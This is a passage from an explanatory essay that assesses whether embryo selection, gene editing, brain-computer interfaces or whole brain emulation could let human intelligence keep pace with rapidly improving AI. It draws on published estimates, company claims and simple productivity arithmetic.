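Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread. The correlation between the polygenic score and IQ is r, so r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The √2 is there because siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population. Finally, m is how far above average the best of a group tends to be. It is about 1.16 for 5 embryos, 1.54 for 10 and 3.24 for 1,000, so going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain.

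Karavani and colleagues used the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests to estimate the gain from selecting embryos for IQ. They paired the genomes at random, simulated the children each pair might have had, and applied a score that predicted 4.3 per cent of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing the best of five gained about 2.5. They assumed that the effects of genetic variants add up and that partners are no more alike genetically than strangers. People actually tend to pair with someone similar, which leaves less variation among their embryos, so the researchers treat their figures as upper bounds.

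Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, had estimated a much larger gain, 11.5 points for the best of ten, but their estimate was for a very good predictor that nobody had. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that goes through their table, they simulated ten million couples and assumed that siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that the test can predict all of this variation. In the formula above, this is equivalent to a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ, more than ten times as much as the 2019 score predicted.

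The average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's IQ. If a score predicts 15 per cent of the variation in IQ and two average parents choose the best of ten embryos, Karavani and colleagues calculate that the child's expected IQ is about 106. But its likely range is 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of being below average. The chosen embryo may also fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, allowed for such losses among real IVF patients and estimated that the best score available in 2016 could achieve a gain of between 0.4 and 0.7 IQ points.

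### What current scores can do

In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that 14 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Choosing the best of ten over an average one gains about 7 points, and choosing the best of five gains about 5. The company says its score accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings. It tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and adjusted the result upwards because the test is not fully reliable.

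*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique, takes its numbers from academic studies of siblings. It puts the best existing academic score at 4.9 per cent and the ceiling for any score of this kind at 14 per cent. A score at that ceiling would yield a gain of about 6 points when selecting from ten embryos. Nucleus's 19 per cent is above the ceiling, but the figures are not quite comparable because the ceiling refers to results on an actual test, whereas Nucleus estimates what its score would predict if the test had no random error. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for genetic enhancement, also expects about 6 points from ten embryos, so the two largely agree on the size of the effect but disagree about whether it is worth having.

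| Basis of the estimate | Share of IQ variation predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues' score | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Ceiling in *Science fictions* | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 13 |
| Nucleus's claim | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24 |

The table applies the formula to all four figures and gives the gains in IQ points. The results are close to every published estimate, which suggests that Nucleus did its arithmetic correctly and that the 19 per cent is the part to question. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Evidence on height suggests the watchdog was right. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 real families with about ten grown children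 each, using a score that predicted 24 per cent of the variation in height, which is more than Nucleus claims for intelligence. In most of the families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

Polygenic scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the training data. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* reports that some of the supposedly genetic effects reflect where people live and how well off they are. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not use polygenic screening yet. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) expects its use to spread anyway because parents want what it offers.

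Nobody can yet check the predictions against adult outcomes. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the data come from modelling and that the first birth after this kind of screening was only in mid-2020.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Choosing among one couple's embryos uses very little of the genetic variation in the human population. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) estimates the effect of one person having every favourable variant found in that population. Suppose 10,000 variants each affect intelligence by the same small amount. The number of favourable variants that people carry then has a standard deviation of roughly 100, the square root of 10,000. Someone like von Neumann, whom Hsu places perhaps 6 standard deviations above average, would have about 600 more favourable variants than the average person.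 Someone with all of them would have thousands more, which Hsu calculates as about 100 standard deviations above average. In his Nautilus essay, he translates this as an IQ of over 1,000.

The figure of 100 is probably too high even on Hsu's assumptions. It holds if about half the population carries each variant, but Hsu thinks the harmful ones are mostly rare. In his example, each harmful variant has a frequency of 10 per cent, so an average person carries 1,000 of the 10,000, and someone 3 standard deviations above average carries 900. If removing 100 harmful variants adds 3 standard deviations, removing all 1,000 adds 30. The 10,000 is also a rough estimate, because the signal Hsu based it on was smaller than the statistical noise.

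Thirty standard deviations would still be an IQ of 550. It is hard to say what that means, because IQ tests compare people with one another and there is nobody to compare such a person with.

The more serious doubt is whether the effects keep adding up. Hsu gives good reasons to think they do among people alive today. Relatives resemble each other in intelligence roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as they would if effects simply added up. Any two rare variants also seldom occur in the same person, so an interaction between them makes little difference across the population. But these reasons apply to people who each carry about 1,000 harmful variants, give or take a hundred. A person with none would combine hundreds of changes that have never occurred together, and no one can tell from existing data whether the changes would help, cancel out or cause disease. Hsu accepts that genes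 interact in complicated ways inside every organism. He thinks people differ mainly in how much they have of each mechanism, which leaves open what happens when someone has far more of all of them at once.

Animal and plant breeding is the best evidence for his view. After more than 100 generations, maize lines bred for high and low oil content differ in that trait by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and progress has not stopped. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens nearly one a day. So breeding can move traits far beyond the range of the original population. But the maize figure is the distance between two lines that breeders pushed in opposite directions, so neither line moved that far. The breeders also grew every generation and could discard plants that did badly. A hundred human generations would take 2,500 years, and any faster method has to skip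 most of the testing that comes from growing each generation.

### Editing and repeated selection

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it can add variants that neither parent has. In Hsu's example, one variant adds about 0.45 IQ points. Ten perfect edits would add 4 or 5 points, about as much as choosing among a few embryos, and a hundred would add 45. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that current methods can't safely make more than a few edits, because each one risks damage elsewhere in the genome.

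Editing embryos would also require knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score doesn't require this, because a variant with no effect can still predict intelligence if it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that raises it. Editing only the variant with no effect into an embryo would not raise intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a more powerful method called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would choose the best of a batch of embryos, take stem cells from them, turn these into sperm and eggs in six months or less, and combine them into a new batch. It would repeat the process until large genetic changes had built up, and only then implant an embryo. If each round gained the full 11.5 points, five rounds would add 57 points in two and a half years. At the 7 points Nucleus claims, they would add 35. Both totals are probably too high, since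 each round leaves less genetic variation to select from, and the scores become less reliable the more the embryos differ genetically from the people in the original data.

No child grows up between the rounds, so nobody would discover a harmful combination until the final children were born or even adult. Shulman and Bostrom add that inbreeding would be a danger unless the process started with many donors, but then the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them.

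The missing step is making working human sperm and eggs from stem cells, which scientists have done in mice. *Iterated embryo selection* reports a median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from such cells will be born by 2033. Repeating the step many times without accumulating errors would be harder. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the full procedure will take more than ten years to develop, possibly several decades.

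### Twenty-five years per round

Iterated selection compresses many genetic generations into a few years, but it doesn't speed up self-improvement in the same way, because the people produced by one round have to grow up before they can do the research behind the next. A child selected today will start doing research around 2052. If the first child from iterated selection were born in 2035, which is optimistic, she would start around 2060.

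The AI timescales are far shorter. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over AI research. Even if AI took over that research twenty years from now, a child selected today would still be at university, and the tenfold acceleration would be complete before she began her career.

Machines could outpace even larger genetic gains while the enhanced children grew up. Suppose, very generously, that repeated selection produced people with a thousand times the research output of anyone alive today. That gain equals about ten doublings. If machine capability doubled only once a year, it would double 25 times before these people started their careers, leaving them about 33,000 times further behind the machines than people are now.

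### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Pearce accepts that this route is too slow. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he estimates that gains from one generation to the next would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. He proposes that adults edit their own genes instead. "Biohackers" would change single genes, then clusters and eventually hundreds, using each gain in intelligence to design the next edit. They could also grow new brain tissue and reshape the skull to make room for it. AI would help by simulating the effects of each edit before anyone tried it. Pearce therefore expects people to drive the intelligence explosion.

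Editing the genes of living adults is the strongest version of the genetic case because it removes the wait for a child to grow up, but other delays remain, including biological ones. An embryo begins as one cell, so an early edit reaches the whole body, whereas an adult brain already has about 86 billion neurons. Pearce mentions machines that could soon load genetic material into 100,000 cells at a time. At that rate, treating every neuron once would take 860,000 batches, even if the machines could reach neurons inside a living skull. Many of the variants that affect intelligence may also act while the brain is forming, in which case changing them at thirty would be too late.

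Self-editors would also have to find out whether an edit had worked. According to *Science fictions*, when a person retakes an IQ test after 30 days, the second score differs from the first by 8 points on average. A self-editor therefore couldn't detect an edit worth half a point without taking the test thousands of times. A package of a hundred edits might show a clear effect, but the self-editor wouldn't know which of them had helped.

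Side effects can take longer to appear. Pearce cites mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene, which learned better but turned out to be more sensitive to pain. He says that randomized trials of such changes in humans would take decades and that ethics committees would probably refuse them. He expects biohackers to go ahead without trials. Skipping trials would save time but remove the main way of learning which edits are safe.

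The simulations are supposed to replace the trials, so an AI would have to predict how hundreds of genetic changes affect a particular living brain. The data for that are much harder to get than the data for improving AI, so an AI good enough to guide Pearce's biohackers would probably arrive after AI that can improve itself. Pearce thinks that digital computers aren't conscious and that this will keep them from becoming superintelligent in the full sense. He may be right about the kind of intelligence he has in mind, but whether humans can keep up depends on what machines can do, and an AI system has already proved an open mathematical conjecture, though no one has established that it was conscious.

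If all of this went well, and adults could complete a round of editing every year and become 20 per cent more capable each time, they would be six times as capable after ten years. That would keep them level with machines that doubled in capability every four years, but machines that doubled every year would improve a thousandfold over the same decade. Software can also be copied without limit, as Pearce himself points out. A developer who improves one AI can run the improvement on every computer it owns, whereas each person has to go through the procedure individually.

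### Which side smarter people would speed up

Hsu could reply that his loop between smarter people and better AI relies on a few exceptional people, and that even small average gains would produce more of them. The psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists for a 1952 book, and Hsu reports that their median scores were around 4 standard deviations above average, a level that fewer than one person in 10,000 reaches. If all parents used embryo selection and gained the 7 points that Nucleus claims, the share of children at that level would roughly quadruple. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, however, IVF is unlikely ever to account for more than about 10 per cent of American births. At that rate of use, the share would rise by about a third, which worldwide would mean some 1,300 more such people a year.

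These people could work on either side of Hsu's loop, but their work would produce results much sooner in AI. A better training method can be in use within months, while a better method of selecting embryos produces its first researchers a generation later. If a genetic round consists of 5 years of laboratory work and 25 years of growing up, the slow-part limit means that even infinitely fast AI could make the round only 1.2 times as fast. Adults who edited their own genes would avoid most of that limit, but as long as AI research still needs people, every gain in their intelligence would also speed up AI progress.

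Genetic enhancement would therefore tend to widen the gap between people and machines, unless somebody first delayed AGI by decades or the enhanced people chose to work on something other than making AI more capable.

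## Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. A surgeon can fit one to an adult, so there is no need to wait twenty-five years for a child to grow up. Engineers can later improve its software without another operation. Some advocates hope these devices will eventually merge human and machine intelligence. The implants now in trials let people with paralysis type, speak or move a cursor, at best about as fast as a healthy person using a keyboard and mouse.

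### The case for merging

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will merge with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects microscopic robots to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He thinks this will make people millions of times more intelligent by 2045. In this future, people would keep up with AI because it would be part of them.

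Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has a similar aim. He thinks people will struggle to keep up with AI partly because they communicate slowly, and he hopes implants will let them send information faster than they can speak or type. In 2024 he forecast rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

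Sam Altman argued in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", that merging with AI is humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes his warning that people could otherwise be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman's idea of a merge ranges from close friendship with a chatbot to copying a whole brain into software. Torres objects that the billionaires who control the technology would never let everyone else join them. Even if price were all that kept most people out, only a minority would keep growing alongside AI, as in Hsu's essay.

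Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and others in January 2026. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, explains in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that he considers a device that helps people understand and imagine more with AI "equally important as AGI itself". OpenAI gives a more modest reason in *Investing in Merge Labs*, saying it wants a natural way for anyone to interact with AI.

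*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain–computer interfaces, describes a "bandwidth problem" in which AI becomes more capable but people's ability to understand and direct it does not grow with it. Pugnet proposes a faster connection and also wants to train AI on brain signals so that it learns human values directly. If that training worked, it would be useful even if people fell far behind, because it would improve the AI's goals rather than people's abilities.

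Musk and Pugnet emphasize the speed of the connection between brain and machine. Kurzweil expects the machine to do part of a person's thinking, which is a much larger change. Nearly all the evidence so far is about the connection.

### How an implant reads intention

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can detect. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became Neuralink's first recipient in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement.

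Software then has to learn what the pulses mean. In a typical calibration, the person tries to follow a moving dot with her hand, so the software knows which movement she intends at each moment. Some neurons fire more when she tries to move right, and others when she tries to move left. A simple decoder estimates the cursor's intended speed in each direction as

v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the firing rate at one electrode, and the weights w are the numbers that best fit the calibration data. The decoder then applies the same weights to new activity, and the cursor moves when she tries to move her hand. Modern decoders use neural networks instead of this sum, but they learn from examples in much the same way.

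Typing works similarly. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), the participants attempted finger movements, software translated their brain activity into letters, and a language model turned the letters into coherent text. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. Implants that restore speech detect attempts to speak. All of these devices decode the movements a person is trying to make, not her reasoning or beliefs.

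The signals drift over time, which makes a decoder less accurate until the user recalibrates it. To compensate for this drift, Neuralink has trained an AI model on recordings from over 50,000 hours of use. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat (2026), Neuralink says some users now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. Advances in AI therefore improve implants, as the case for parallel growth requires.

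### Merge Labs' alternative

Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and today's implants reach only a few millimetres into the brain. Deeper implants risk more damage, and scar tissue weakens the signal over time. Merge Labs wants to connect to neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", according to a company statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026).

Merge Labs' first approach combines ultrasound with proteins. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres through the brain, and co-founder Sumner Norman told Core Memory that it can resolve details of 100 microns (0.1 mm). A cube of cortex that size still holds dozens of neurons, and existing ultrasound methods mostly track blood flow, which lags behind neurons' firing by a second or more. The company would put proteins into neurons to make their activity more visible to ultrasound. The device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain,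 and perhaps later outside the head. Ultrasound can also change what neurons do, so the same method might eventually write to the brain as well.

Most of this technology does not yet exist in a usable form. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania expects the work to take many years. If it succeeds, the technology would reach far more of the brain than electrodes do, and healthy people might be willing to use it.

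### What the devices can do now

Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Musk had predicted a thousand recipients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the American regulator has allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. Some of the electrode threads implanted in Arbaugh, the first participant, pulled out of his brain within weeks, and engineers had to change the software to restore his control of the cursor. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's claim that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, with no serious harm from the device.

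In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor. Such tests typically ask people to click on one square in a grid. Picking one square out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, so a person who does this every second transmits 10 bits per second. Neuralink says able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), but nobody has independently checked the comparison.

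Speech is the fastest way to produce text. Neuralink reported in October that a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, had reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that the company has not published a full paper or said whether 75 was the average or the maximum. University teams reached similar speeds in 2023, though the Stanford team's system got 23.8 per cent of words wrong.

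The best evidence of everyday use comes from the University of California, Davis. A man with ALS used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that the man works full time. The gain is enormous for someone who has lost the ability to speak, but it would be much smaller for a healthy person, who can already talk.

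Neuralink's trials admit only people with severe paralysis or loss of speech, so they cannot show whether an implant would make a healthy person more capable. In 2025 a team at Meta used external sensors to decode sentences from the magnetic fields around healthy volunteers' brains while they typed. The decoder got about a third of the characters wrong, and the volunteers were already producing the text with their fingers.

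Writing to the brain is less advanced than reading from it, and nobody has written a fact or a skill into a human brain. Neuralink's Blindsight implant is meant to turn camera images into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, but the company has published results only in monkeys. Musk had promised a first human implant by the end of 2025. University researchers have produced simple sensations in people, including touch on a paralysed hand and points of light that a blind woman could combine into basic shapes.

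### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that deliberate human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. In one of their examples, a fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character adds only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They get similar figures for other activities, including solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games.

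The table applies the typist's conversion to other rates. The figures for ordinary typing and reading are rough averages, and the conversion ignores errors.

| Activity | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by implant, Brown University | 22 | 2 |
| Typing by implant, Neuralink | 40 | 3 |
| Ordinary typing | 50 | 4 |
| Speech by implant, Neuralink | 75 | 6 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 10 |
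| Conversation | 140 | 12 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |

Speech implants now produce words faster than an ordinary typist and about half as fast as conversation. Neuralink's goal for its speech trial is 140 words per minute, which would let users communicate with computers as fast as people who talk to them do today.

Better hardware could carry much more information. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports over 200 bits per second in preclinical tests of an implant from the company Paradromics. This rate measures how much the electrodes can pick up, which may be far more than a person can deliberately express. Zheng and Meister argue that thought runs at about the same rate as behaviour, so Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate he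 could already reach by telephone.

An advocate could reply that language is a poor measure of thought. An architect who imagines a building has to spend hours drawing it, and an implant that read the image directly might save most of that time. This would be a gain if the image were as detailed as the drawing. But people often discover while drawing that they haven't decided where the stairs go, and an implant could not transmit a decision they haven't made.

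### What a faster link would speed up

Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of her working time typing, clicking and reading, and the rest thinking. A quarter is probably an overestimate of the time an implant could save. By the slow-part limit, an infinitely fast link would make her 1.33 times as productive. At the current pace, AI software efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months, so machines would match that gain in about eight weeks. If communication took up half her time, the same link would double her output, and machines would match that in about 4.5 months. In either case, the link would raise her productivity only once, while the machines would keep improving.

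Better implants could bring further gains, but they take time to test. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that Neuralink's speech trial will enrol about six people and will mainly measure harm from the device or the surgery during the first 12 months. Developers can update decoding software overnight, but new hardware or a new site in the brain needs a trial of this kind. If, at today's pace, people must absorb each advance within 18 months to stay no more than sixteen times behind AI, a year of safety checks leaves six months for everything else. At ten times today's pace, the 18 months would shrink to eight weeks.

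### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that trying to keep up with AI is hopeless. On the book's website, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare an enhanced human to a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse that can match a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would finish the car long before the horse, even if they started on the horse twenty years earlier.

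They also question what an implant would add. Screens already deliver information from the internet to the brain, and the visual system is good at absorbing words. To teach someone faster than reading does, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with what she already believes and can do. Scientists are far from understanding the "data format" the brain uses to store any of this. If they began to work it out, AI researchers might use the partial findings to build better AI before anyone could build the implant.

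Their point about screens is the more persuasive of the two. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses already take in about a billion bits per second, nearly all of which the brain discards. A student stuck on a proof has usually read every line. She needs to see why it works, and sending her the same lines faster would not help.

The horse analogy shows that enhancement would probably come too late, not that it would be useless. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves favour it, though not as a substitute for halting AI research. The analogy also leaves out a simpler way for a horse to keep up with a car, which is to ride in a trailer pulled by an engine.

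### Adding tissue or hardware that thinks

The best reply to the slow-part limit is to enlarge the part that thinks. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares connecting the brain to computers with connecting it to brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. The additions could sit outside the skull, so its size would not limit them.

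Kitamura's paper is purely theoretical. He writes the brain's processing capacity as Φ and adds the capacity of the computer or the organoid to it. He assumes that either addition could grow without limit with good enough engineering. He then requires that a person's own brain do any processing that determines whether she has validly agreed to something. The flow of information between her brain and the computer cannot exceed Φ, because her brain has to process it. She can therefore validly consent to only a fixed amount of what the computer does, however powerful it becomes.

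This limit does not apply to organoids in Kitamura's model because he treats them as part of the brain. But the more tissue a person adds, the greater the risk that she is no longer the same person. Kitamura recommends combining organoids with a computer, which can supply some of the capacity and reduce the amount of new tissue needed. In his equations, however, the limit on consent rises only when the tissue grows, which also increases the risk to identity. To keep up with AI that improves exponentially, she would have to keep adding tissue, so the combination only delays the problem.

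The practical difficulties are at least as serious. Organoids are usually only a few millimetres across, because cells in the middle die without a blood supply. Even if scientists solved this and capacity rose in proportion to tissue, a person who started level with machines that double in capability every 4.5 months would need the equivalent of 256 brains after three years, or about 350 kilograms of additional tissue. Computer hardware would be far easier to expand, but Kitamura's limit on consent would then apply.

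### Whether the person keeps pace

Neuralink has already connected an AI system to an implant. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant in the speech trial can give instructions to an agent based on Grok, an AI model from Musk's AI company, and the agent carries them out on a computer. The feature is a prototype, and Neuralink has published no data on its accuracy or reliability. The prototype gives a man who cannot speak the same access to AI as anyone with a keyboard. If Grok becomes more capable, he can get more done, but so can everyone else who uses it, with or without an implant.

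One could object that this draws the boundary of a person too narrowly. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a man's mind if he has lost his memory and relies on the notebook in its place. The case would be even stronger for an AI model that someone consults all day through an implant. On this view, improving the model also improves the person.

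Even if that view of the mind is right, it does not make the biological part more useful. At 10 bits per second, a person can make one choice per second among about a thousand options. If the attached machine makes a thousand such choices in the same second, she makes about 0.1 per cent of the decisions. She could still make the most important ones, such as what the machine should work on, and this may matter a great deal to her. But if the machine has to wait for her, it falls behind an identical machine that doesn't, so her competitors have a reason to leave humans out of their own systems.

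A person merged with an AI through a brain implant could still be said to grow more capable as long as her judgement added something to what the machine did alone. A good implant might help her contribute more of that judgement. But a faster connection would not improve her judgement, and she would need better judgement to keep contributing as the machine improved.

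## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed software copy of a particular brain on a computer. An implant connects the brain to faster machines but leaves the brain as slow as before, whereas an emulated person would run on those machines and think faster on a faster computer. She could also copy herself, keep backups and edit her own mind without surgery, and the improved version would not need twenty-five years to grow up. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that to match nonbiological systems in the long run, we "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely".

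Emulation would remove more biological limits than any other kind of enhancement. It is also the furthest from working, since nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm.

### How to copy a brain

*Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, was the first detailed roadmap for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that extrapolating existing technology could achieve emulation but not AI. AI now looks more likely to arrive first.

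To emulate a whole brain, a laboratory has to preserve it, scan it, reconstruct its wiring from the images, model how its cells behave, and run the model on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on these steps since 2008.

Technicians preserve a dead brain's structure with chemicals. They usually scan the brain by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method swells the tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so that the synapses, where neurons connect, are visible under an ordinary light microscope. This method also shows which proteins are present, which electron microscopes reveal little about, but like slicing, it destroys the brain.

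Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes, which can take 40 hours or more for one mouse neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that an AI tool from Google cuts this work by a factor of about 80, so progress in AI is already helping emulation. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. It would have to fall to one cent for a map of a human brain to cost about a billion dollars.

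The fourth step is the hardest. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how each one responds to its inputs. To learn this, researchers record living brains, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, the most anyone has recorded at once is about half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammal brains to remain extremely difficult, so researchers would have to infer what the neurons do from their structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

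Learning is harder still to model. Most current models keep the strength of every connection fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post from 2026, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory. Researchers can't directly watch synapses change over several days, because imaging them in enough detail destroys the tissue.

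Running the model depends mostly on money. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 AI chips, which would spend most of their time moving data.

### The largest brains so far

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Largest part mapped | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 (whole body) | Everything, in several individuals | Whole nervous system; crawls but cannot learn |
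| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Whole brain; reproduces activity for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% | Nearly 10 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The fruit fly has the largest brain ever completely mapped. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that in September 2026 biologists at the Janelia Research Campus and computer scientists at Google announced a map of a male fly's brain with more than 300 million connections. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a mouse model that ran on one of the world's fastest supercomputers and drew on databases of cell types and connections.

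The human model is large but limited. Researchers at Fudan University in China guessed its wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one has. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate.

None of these models has everything Schons considers necessary for an emulation, including wiring that changes with experience. Zanichelli and colleagues use the word only for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate her style but would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one she never wrote down.

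A dispute in March 2026 showed how easily people blur this distinction. The start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly, and its model of over 125,000 neurons controlled a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. But *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had combined existing models of the brain and the body. Eon acknowledged that it could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. One of its own advisers, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

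### Uploading and an economy of copies

Chalmers sees emulation as the most promising way for people to remain part of a world with superhuman minds. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he said that integration, the outcome he prefers, would mean uploading and then enhancing ourselves. Once uploaded, people would have the same kind of hardware as the AI systems around them and could improve step by step. There are two ways to upload a brain. Machines could replace its parts gradually, or a laboratory could scan the whole brain and load the result into a computer.

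In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that emulations, or "ems", arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and uses standard economics and social science to work out the consequences. As long as a copied worker earns more than her hardware costs, someone has a reason to make another copy, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running her. In his scenario, most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people and typically run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. Their economy doubles every month or so, far faster than any past growth, though Hanson doubts that a single AI project could suddenly take off.

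In Hanson's scenario, ordinary people have stopped working and live on their investments. They may be rich, but their intelligence has not kept up with that of machines. At best, human and machine intelligence grow together only for the few hundred people who get copied, an even smaller minority than the one in Hsu's essay.

The scenario also depends on ems being cheap. *Will whole brain emulation matter* estimates that an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run at today's prices, 40 to 200 times what a senior professional costs for the same hours of thought. Cheaper computers would eventually close that gap. But if AI can already do the work for less by then, companies will have no reason to hire ems even at human wages, and the copying that drives Hanson's economy won't begin.

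### Before self-improving AI or after it

Schons thinks the first emulation of a fly or a small fish could arrive within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will bring the dates forward much, because the work involves dozens of dependent steps on physical tissue.

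More money might help, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, but an effort on the scale of AI investment would have to begin soon. The forum post predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Emulation would have to arrive decades before Schons's later dates to come before AGI on that timeline.

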